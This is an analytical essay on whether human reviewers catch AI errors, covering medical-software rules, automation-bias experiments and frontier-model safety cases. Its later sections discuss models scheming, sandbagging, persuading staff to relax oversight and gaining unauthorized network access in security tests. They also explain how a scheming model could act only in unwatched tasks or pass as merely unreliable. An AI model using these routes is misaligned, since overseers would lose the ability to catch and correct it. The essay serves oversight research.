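Suppose two hospitals use the same exempt software. Clinicians at the first hospital read the sources and catch 90% of the software's errors, while clinicians at the second are rushed and catch only 20%. The software is exempt at both hospitals, even though the second misses 80% of the errors and the first misses 10%.

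The FDA comes close to asking for evidence that review works. It writes that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to see whether their design meets the fourth criterion. But it doesn't specify those cases or set a passing score, and a usability test could show that clinicians find and understand the explanation without showing that they catch errors.

The AI Act's text goes further, because it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively". A regulator could read that as requiring results, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but learning whether overseers would press it at the right moment requires observing them as they work on realistic cases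 that include known failures.

A provider might use a training slide or an on-screen message to make users aware of automation bias, but they may still show it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an employer might give reviewers only thirty seconds per case even after the provider has explained the risk.

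### Why regulators settle for enabled review

One practical reason for a rule about design is that a developer can tell before launch whether its software complies, because it controls what the software displays and can document this. It doesn't control how carefully people at each hospital read the display. The catch rate can also change with the users, the cases and the version of the software, so a legal minimum catch rate might require repeated testing.

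Regulators also want useful products to reach people sooner. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the January guidance as part of a more hands-off approach meant to promote wider use of AI-enabled products and speed them to market. Patients could benefit even if clinicians review the software imperfectly. If a tool prevents 200 mistakes that doctors would have made alone and introduces 50 that they fail to catch, patients are better off with it, assuming the mistakes are equally harmful. A regulator needs to know both numbers to make this comparison.

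Another argument for lighter regulation is that clinicians are trained, licensed and answerable for their decisions, so the law can trust them to weigh a recommendation as they would a colleague's advice. The law firm Cooley takes this view in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and criticizes the FDA as too cautious. It notes that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004.

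Cooley is right that one old paper is weak evidence for a rule with such large effects. But the paper's age doesn't show that the bias has gone away, and researchers have since measured how often clinicians catch AI errors. Experience with urgent decisions also doesn't show that a physician has time to examine the software's reasoning as well as the patient. A company that believes physicians can do both could test them, and the results would be better evidence than either the 2004 paper or an appeal to professional experience.

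Critics of the exemption make a similar point about non-urgent decisions. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post on the guidance, calls it a sound principle that clinicians should understand why software recommends something, but warns that the quality of explanations will vary and that automation bias is real. The policy scholar Ben Green argues more broadly that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies expect. Holding professionals responsible for missed errors may encourage care, but it does not make subtle errors easier to see.

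A stronger objection to measurement is that testing every product at every hospital would be expensive. Regulators could require testing only for software whose errors could cause serious harm. Before claiming the exemption, the maker of the chemotherapy software could give a sample of oncologists some rankings with deliberate errors and count how many of the errors they catch. Catch rates could still differ between hospitals, but the test would show whether most oncologists approve the wrong drug even when the software gives them everything they need to review a ranking.

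## The case against counting on human checkers

A rule that rewards reviewable design relies on people to review well. On the strict view of human checking, regulators and engineers should not rely on them until someone has shown that the reviewing works. An old argument for this view is that automation leaves people with a job they do badly. A newer argument is that institutions can benefit from a checker who catches very little.

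### Watching a machine that usually works

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the older argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) summarizes her objection that people are poorly suited to monitoring a system that usually works and to intervening when it fails in unfamiliar ways. Operators who no longer do the work by hand also lose the skill they need to step in.

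Better automation can make a human reviewer's job harder. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 outputs a day. If the AI gets 10% of them wrong, she corrects about ten a day and has good reason to stay alert. If it gets 0.1% wrong, she sees about one error every ten days, and on most days careful reading finds nothing. Naito writes that reviewers check less when errors are rare, and miss a disproportionate share of them. If a developer cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1% but the catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, the uncaught errors in 10,000 outputs fall from 10 to 5. They would have fallen to 1 if the catch rate had stayed at 90%.

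*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) explains such lapses by how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to the task that a machine seems to handle well. This is often a sensible way to manage a workload, which helps explain why telling people to be careful achieves so little. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites their review for the finding that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

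Linda Skitka and colleagues found both forms of automation bias in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Some volunteers had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid, and others had only the instruments. Those with the aid made omission errors, missing events that it failed to flag. Some also made commission errors, following its advice when the instruments showed it was wrong. The volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring. The aid was much simpler than today's AI, but the experiment showed that people can overlook an error even when they have the information to catch it.

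### A checker on paper

Green's main concern is what happens when governments count on checkers anyway. He examined 41 documents on human oversight of public algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial risk-scoring tools. He found three approaches and argues that none of them reliably protects people:

- Some rules restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone. An official who clicks "approve" on every case can satisfy them.
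- Others let officials override the algorithm, but people often override it in the wrong cases.
- Others demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They expect reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and people tend to give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasizes.

In one of Green's examples, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

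Green argues that such policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make flawed tools look acceptable. He writes that if officials must often override an algorithm because nobody trusts it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He criticizes a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. There is no reason to use the score if it only confirms the sentence a judge would have chosen anyway. To improve sentences, it has to influence them, and then its errors can influence them too.

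Oversight policies also affect who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a system's failure without real control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Green sees blame shift in the same way in government, from the leaders who choose an algorithm to the frontline staff who work with it.

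Developers therefore seem to have little incentive to find out whether review works. A developer who gets credit for an untested reviewer saves money on assurance and can point to the reviewer's approval when an error gets through. Requiring evidence that review works before giving any credit for it would remove the first benefit.

Green's proposal goes further than a zero-credit rule, which would still let a developer release a system that was safe enough with nobody checking it. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

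Green claims that in the great majority of studies, people fail to catch a system's errors. He also cites an exception, an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. It therefore matters what people had to do in the studies that support his claim.

### Second-guessing a risk score

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, including two experiments of his own. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen built a risk score from the records of 47,141 US defendants released before trial, about 30% of whom had missed a court date or been arrested again. They then asked 554 online workers to read 25 profiles each and estimate each defendant's chance of doing either. About half the workers, chosen at random, also saw the score. All could earn a bonus for accuracy.

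The workers who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score alone. The more confident people were in their performance, the worse they tended to do, and their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. When the score suggested a higher risk than people would otherwise have estimated, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was black.

In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score. Almost all of them helped people predict better than they did without a score. But whichever way the score was presented, people could not judge how accurate it was or adjust how much they relied on it to match. The improvement doesn't support a safety case that relies on human checking, which needs evidence that people improve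 the software's predictions.

Participants in these experiments had almost no independent way to check the score. The profiles contained the five facts that the score used, plus race and gender, and nobody can look up whether a defendant will come back to court next month. A doctor who can compare a drafted dose with the pharmacy record is in a much better position. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how well people second-guess predictions, but weaker evidence about how well they check facts.

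The participants were also not judges, who may ignore a score rather than defer to it. After Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. Judges released only slightly more defendants that way than before. The share rose to 35%, then declined toward its earlier level. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that earlier studies of judges relied on observational data or hypothetical cases, and describes the first field experiment to give a real judge scores in randomly selected cases.

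### When fixing an error takes effort

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task with definite right answers. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it, such as a company's emissions for 2020, which the workers believed an AI had extracted. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker judged ten figures. The researchers scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

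Some workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort. They did, but the effort seems to have made them more reluctant to reject anything, rather than worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. That reluctance still matters when a missed error, such as a dangerous dose, does much more harm than a false alarm.

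The type of error made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82% of figures containing slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count, even though those rules appeared on every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting distinction, and 79% of workers rejected it. If an AI stopped making slips but kept misapplying rules, the overall catch rate would fall toward 31%, even with the same people checking.

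If the 90% threshold in the car standard, ISO 26262, applied to catch rates, these workers' checking would not justify less rigor for any of these types of error.

Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers nor starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones had a clear effect. But workers with a less favorable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

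The workers were not experts, and they spent less than a minute on a typical table. But the test was easier than real review in one respect, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. A reviewer who finds an error every few days has less reason to stay alert.

### Checking that adds errors

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that supports what you already believe. The researchers suspected that people who know an AI is usually right will look for signs that it is right again.

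In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with a chatbot and then answered again. The researchers had recorded the chatbot's own answers beforehand and chosen the questions so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four. People's accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71% after the discussion, but the chatbot alone would have scored 75%.

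The published figures also show how the people lost ground:

| | Model alone | After people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors that remained | 192 | 120 |
| Correct answers lost | 0 | about 103 |
| Total not answered correctly, out of 768 | 192 | about 223 |

People caught 72 of the model's 192 errors, or about 38%. But they also failed to accept about 18% of its correct answers, which did more harm than the catches did good. Even giving human checking zero credit would therefore have overstated its value here.

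Even the 38% may overstate the checkers' ability. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot itself argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. Reading the arguments did not clearly improve their accuracy overall. It did make them more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

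The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. For each question, the freelancers saw a written answer from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, which was again right 75% of the time. After the research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the group that could earn $15 for every correct answer.

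Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims. For example, an answer about contract law may state the rule correctly but misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule sees that the AI stated it correctly and trusts the conclusion more.

The freelancers were right 74% of the time. Those who also received AI-written suggestions on what to research scored 73%, and experts judged only about 40% of those suggestions likely to help. A separate group of ten people who did their research without seeing an AI answer also scored 73%. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, though two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer held the best researchers back, but the results give no sign that 20 minutes of checking made the AI's answers more reliable.

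### When checking works

The participants in these experiments were mostly non-experts working on unfamiliar tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this explains much of the bias. In their comparison, all four studies that found no automation bias had tested experts on tasks that fit their own work. Three studies did find bias in that setting, but the evidence was much weaker. The other studies that found bias tested online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks outside their jobs, such as medical students labeling articles by topic.

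The survey covers little more than a dozen studies on this point, and its counts don't quite add up. It also can't separate the effects of expertise and motivation, since the experts had both. But it is a good reason not to assume that a specialist will miss as many errors as an online worker. Someone who holds the strict view can accept this and still want the specialist tested, because a smaller bias does not establish a high catch rate.

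Expertise helps most when the person has knowledge the AI lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed either alone. On factual questions, the participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy works as long as people can fill gaps in the model's knowledge, and it becomes less useful as those gaps shrink. A checker with access to facts outside the model, such as a patient who can say which medicines she actually takes, has a more lasting advantage.

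Checking also works better when it is much easier than doing the task. Suppose an AI reads a 60-page contract, reports that the customer can cancel at any time, and quotes the clause on page 41. A lawyer can check the clause in a minute without reading the other 59 pages. An explanation that points to evidence like this helps her catch a mistake, but a list of the factors behind a reoffending score does not help a judge, who has nothing to compare the prediction with. This difference may partly explain why explanations help in some studies but only increase trust in others, which Green cites.

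Quotations don't help reviewers catch omissions, such as a penalty clause on page 52 that the AI overlooked. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that tired reviewers may look only at what the AI has highlighted, so a developer who measures how often people catch false statements still doesn't know how often they catch omissions.

According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people also rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view of their own. When they form a view first and then compare it with the AI's, they use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately. But they then have to do much of the work the AI was supposed to save, so an organization might reserve this procedure for its most dangerous decisions.

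Having checkers form an opinion before they see the AI's answer is not enough if they lack relevant knowledge. In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants recorded an opinion first and still moved strongly toward the AI's answer. People whose opinion is barely better than a guess have little reason to resist a fluent argument.

Reviewers also need enough time. Naito's condition is that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. If 200 outputs a day need five minutes each, reviewing them takes 1,000 minutes. Two reviewers with 400 minutes each must either leave 40 outputs unread or spend only four minutes on each. Naito cites evidence that when promotion leaves patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. Hiring may not solve the problem for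 long. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only about 2.6 years of growth.

Organizations can improve some of these conditions. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody avoids extra work by accepting a wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues mention prompting people to think slowly, holding them accountable for their decisions, and running "reliance drills" that test whether staff depend too much on an AI. But holding reviewers accountable for errors they have no means of finding creates the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

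A pharmacist might calculate a dose from the patient's weight and kidney function before seeing the AI's suggestion, and have time to investigate any difference. A test could well show that she catches enough errors to justify less rigorous safety assurance for the AI. But an official who has one minute to approve each risk score, and no other information about the person, has little chance of catching an error, so his approval should not count toward the system's safety.

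## The dispute over frontier models: how much rigor when controllability is unknown

A hospital can test a pharmacist by giving her cases with known dosing errors and counting how many she catches. Testing whether an AI company's staff would catch a model that was hiding what it did is much harder. Some researchers worry that a frontier model could be misaligned (pursue goals its developers did not intend) and could scheme (pursue those goals covertly). Companies have few real cases for estimating how often their staff would notice in time. Engineers who tie rigor to controllability must therefore choose a level of rigor without knowing how controllable the system is.

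### DeepMind's inability argument

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that covered its use inside the company. They did not try to prove that the model's goals were benign. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its goals were bad, because it lacked the necessary abilities. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how people use and watch it.
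2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. The evidence was its results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Phuong and colleagues inferred how stealthy a model would need to be from a comparison with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same.

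The controls companies already use on their employees are a reasonable starting point for frontier models. Large companies give thousands of employees access to important systems without knowing what each of them wants. Some employees are bound to be resentful or corrupt, but code review, access limits and logs make serious sabotage difficult. If a model is worse than most of these people at covering its tracks, the same controls should usually stop it. The developer can also test a model's abilities directly, but nobody has a reliable way to read its goals.

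Requiring both abilities makes the argument more robust. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has dangerous stealth despite its test results, and a 10% chance that it has situational awareness. The chance that it has both is only 1% if the two are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they tend to develop together.

This is an argument about inability, but it also depends on controllability, because the better the oversight, the more stealth a model needs. If nobody reads the logs, a model can succeed at sabotage even if it is bad at hiding it.

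### The external review

In April 2026, six reviewers from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The review took about four person-months and used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. Reviewers using this method look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. The developer must answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

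All six first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then mapped the deployed system, worked out how it could cause severe harm, checked the logic, weighed the evidence and built arguments against the conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's confirmation bias. They worked from public documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

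DeepMind had not published a rating of how critical the system was, so the reviewers made their own from the three factors that carmakers use:

- **Severity.** They counted an incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The harms they considered, such as an attack on the energy supply or help with a biological weapon, belong in the highest class of any recognized scale.
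- **Exposure.** DeepMind had not said whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. The reviewers judged exposure to be substantial either way.
- **Controllability.** Covert behavior is hard to detect by definition. DeepMind also had not specified who would review the model's work, how fast they could intervene or how they could shut it down. The reviewers concluded that nobody could assume controllability was high.

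In the car standard, ISO 26262, a hazard with the highest severity and exposure and the worst controllability gets grade D, the strictest. The reviewers likewise concluded that the system needed the most stringent assurance, including a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, diverse evidence and an independent assessment. The published safety case fell short of this, a gap the reviewers said was not unique to DeepMind and "reflects the current state of the field".

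Under ISO 26262, engineers choose the stricter class when in doubt, and treating unknown controllability as poor fits that rule. The strict view of human checking leads to the same answer, so both views require the same rigor for frontier models until someone produces evidence about the oversight.

DeepMind's case included little of that evidence, and the reviewers wrote that oversight was "assumed, not evidenced". DeepMind had cited "threat modelling and examples" for its claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. They suggested measuring how well human reviewers and automated monitors perform against an adversary in realistic conditions.

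In DeepMind's one relevant measurement, a test of whether models could sabotage people's decisions, the models swayed those decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. People therefore resisted or detected at most 65% of the attempts, and at most 44% with the most successful model. A carmaker would need a figure of at least 90% before it could reduce the required rigor.

The reviewers also doubted that the tests showed a lack of ability. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depended on the same insight, that the model had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Most tests examined the model on its own, although in deployment it might have tools, memory and instructions that give it a lot of information about its surroundings. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini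 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the tested skills, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

They also argued that either ability might be enough by itself. For example, a model without stealth might openly persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either is enough, the 10% figures above give a 19% chance that the model has at least one, instead of a 1% chance that it has both.

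DeepMind has a partial defense. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. A research paper needs less evidence than a deployment decision, and publishing the argument opened it to useful criticism. The reviewers concluded that the evidence did not justify DeepMind's confidence that the model could not cause severe harm, but they did not claim that it would.

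### Severe harm without stealth

Two software failures suggest that severe harm does not require stealth. In both cases, nobody was hiding anything, yet a faulty change passed the company's ordinary controls. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate puts the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more.

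Knight's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a clear example. A defender of DeepMind could also object that both were accidents. An accident shows that a harmful change can get past ordinary checks, but not that a saboteur could find such a change and get it through.

How much stealth a saboteur needs depends partly on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose checks catch 99% of harmful changes. If the company shuts a model down the first time it catches one, the model has only about a 1% chance of success. If staff instead treat each caught change as an honest mistake, fix it and keep using the model, a model that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. That model needs little stealth because it only has to look unreliable. The comparison with employees is weaker if staff forgive a model for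 errors that would get a person investigated.

The reviewers also described how a company's own mistake could lead to harm. In one scenario, a researcher tests an AI agent in an environment that is meant to be isolated but has unrestricted internet access, which the agent uses to get out. They rated this as moderately plausible. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, later disclosed similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

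People were also slow to find these incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. In August, Anthropic discovered that this search had missed some transcripts, and only then identified the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Unauthorized access is much less serious than severe harm, but a delay of more than six months would be far too long if a model were causing severe harm.

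### Other ways to decide how much evidence is enough

Companies and researchers also set the level of rigor in ways that do not start from the three factors.

| What determines the rigor | What it takes for granted | Where controllability enters |
|---|---|---|
| What the model is able to do | Tests reveal dangerous abilities | Mainly after the model crosses a threshold and the developer has to show that safeguards work |
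| How confident the decision-maker must be | Someone has already judged how critical the system is | As one claim among many in the safety case |
| How much assurance an audit must give | Someone has already decided how costly a wrong conclusion would be | As something for auditors to investigate |

Companies' own safety frameworks mostly start from what a model can do. Before releasing a model, DeepMind compares it with "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. If the model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled test will not reach the critical level. This approach is sound because a model that cannot write working attack code cannot use it against a power grid, even if nobody is watching. But capability thresholds are a poor guide to accidents such as Knight's, which required no dangerous skill.

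People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, considered the risk that AI could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

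Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a company can combine ability with controllability in an argument about misalignment. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then that severe misalignment is unlikely, and only then considers whether it could prevent the harm. It calls prevention "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. If that means less than 90%, the car standard would not reduce the required rigor.

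In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had read only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

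Evidence of limited capability becomes outdated as models improve. If a later model has strong covert capabilities, Anthropic will have to rely on alignment training and safeguards, which METR found less persuasive. It would then need evidence about controllability that it did not need while its models were weaker.

Another approach is to require more confidence for more critical systems. Stephen Barrett, who later led the external review of DeepMind's case, argued for this with Fox and other colleagues in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). Frontier AI has no equivalent of ISO 26262, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

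One attempt to put numbers on part of a safety case about cyberattacks involved seven components that all had to hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). Because every component has to hold, confidence in the conclusion can't exceed confidence in the weakest one. If a company is only 80% confident that oversight works, it can't be more than 80% confident in a conclusion that requires working oversight, however good its other evidence is.

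In their hypothetical example, the company must detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. They question whether staff would follow the emergency procedure under pressure. Even if staff did, seven days would help only with harms that build up slowly, unlike Knight Capital's trading losses, which took 45 minutes.

### Levels of confidence in an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of AI companies. An AAL measures how much confidence an audit provides, whereas the car industry's similarly named ASIL specifies how much rigor a hazard requires. An auditor could therefore be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

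| Level | What auditors examine | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, over a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | One or more systems and wider company practice, over months, with interviews and internal records | $1 million or more | Problems outside the areas sampled; hidden training runs |
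| AAL-3 | Any part of the company, over several years, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | The whole company, continuously, on the assumption that it may be trying to deceive them | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The AI Assurance Level (AAL) proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As of January 2026, it rated AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. It leaves open which level each kind of system needs, but favors higher levels for risks that cause more concern and for companies with strong incentives to cut corners. A company with excellent human oversight would not automatically qualify for a lighter audit, but an auditor at AAL-2 could check whether staff followed the approval process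 before a release.

By this measure, reviewers had little access in both misalignment reviews. DeepMind's reviewers used public documents and METR's October reviewers read a single internal report, whereas even AAL-1 normally includes direct access to several versions of the model. They could find gaps in a company's argument but could not observe how well its oversight worked.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature, because there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without such methods, more access would not let auditors certify that a model is safe in this respect. Auditors can still usefully check whether a safeguard is running. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month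 gap in a classifier that is part of its defenses against chemical and biological risks.

### Rating a model with no fixed use

Car engineers rate one malfunction in one driving situation at a time. A general-purpose model has no single function that can fail, so each of the three factors needs some adjustment.

If engineers rate severity by the worst thing a model could do in any use, every capable model falls in the top class, and the rating no longer helps them decide where to focus. The car scale also puts one death in the same class as a thousand. Rating each use separately is more informative. A model that only summarizes meetings can usually do limited damage, even if nobody checks the summaries. In one of the external reviewers' scenarios, the same model can change a cloud service's settings and could cut off payment processors and hospitals.

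The car standard measures exposure as a share of driving time, and a situation that takes up 0.5% of that time gets a low class, E2. Models need a different unit, because a company that runs a million tasks a day will meet a dangerous situation 5,000 times a day if it arises in 0.5% of them. Dangerous situations also add up across a fleet of cars, but each car has its own driver, while a single team may have to watch every copy of the model.

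Controllability is the hardest to carry over because a scheming model, unlike a mechanical fault, could choose when to cause harm. Suppose staff catch 99% of harmful actions in 99% of a model's tasks, and nobody watches the remaining 1%. If the model makes harmful mistakes at random, staff catch about 98% of them. If it is scheming, it could cause harm only in the unwatched tasks, and staff would catch nothing. It would have to know which tasks those were, so DeepMind had good reason to test for situational awareness.

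The three factors can therefore work for ordinary mistakes if the developer rates each use and counts exposure across all copies. For scheming, the relevant catch rate is the one in the least-watched place the model can reach. An average is misleading because the model might look for the weakest point, as security engineers assume an attacker will.

Rating each use separately can hide risks that arise from the combination. The external reviewers warn that many copies of a model, each with modest permissions, could together have something close to an administrator's control of the whole network. Brundage and colleagues point out that safe components can add up to an unsafe system. Catching such risks requires assessing the company as a whole, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.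 In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a company "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessing one model at its public release.

Developers can also make a use of a model more controllable without knowing the model's goals. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed, and engineers could have stopped the rollout. A staged release reduces the damage from a careless engineer, an unreliable model or a scheming one, much as a limit on how hard a lane-centering system can turn the wheel reduces the damage from its errors. The developer must show that the model cannot disable such a limit, which may be difficult if the model also helps to write the release software.

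## How often clinicians catch AI errors

Clinicians are easier to test than the people who oversee frontier models. Researchers choose cases with known answers, make some of the AI's advice wrong, and count how often people still answer correctly. Catch rates in these studies range from under 20% to almost 90%, so a safety case needs a catch rate measured on the task it covers.

### Reading images

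The best-known experiment concerns mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of what the image shows that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, they also saw a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

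| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of errors caught. Even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, corrected fewer than half of the errors.

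The Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), describes the gap between the last two columns as a fall in accuracy. But those columns compare cases where the AI's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, not the same cases with and without AI, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

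The radiologists also rejected about one in five correct suggestions. If that rate applies to the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40, the most experienced group got about 28.5 of the 40 right, hardly more than the AI's 28. The least experienced group got about 25, so their checking made the result worse.

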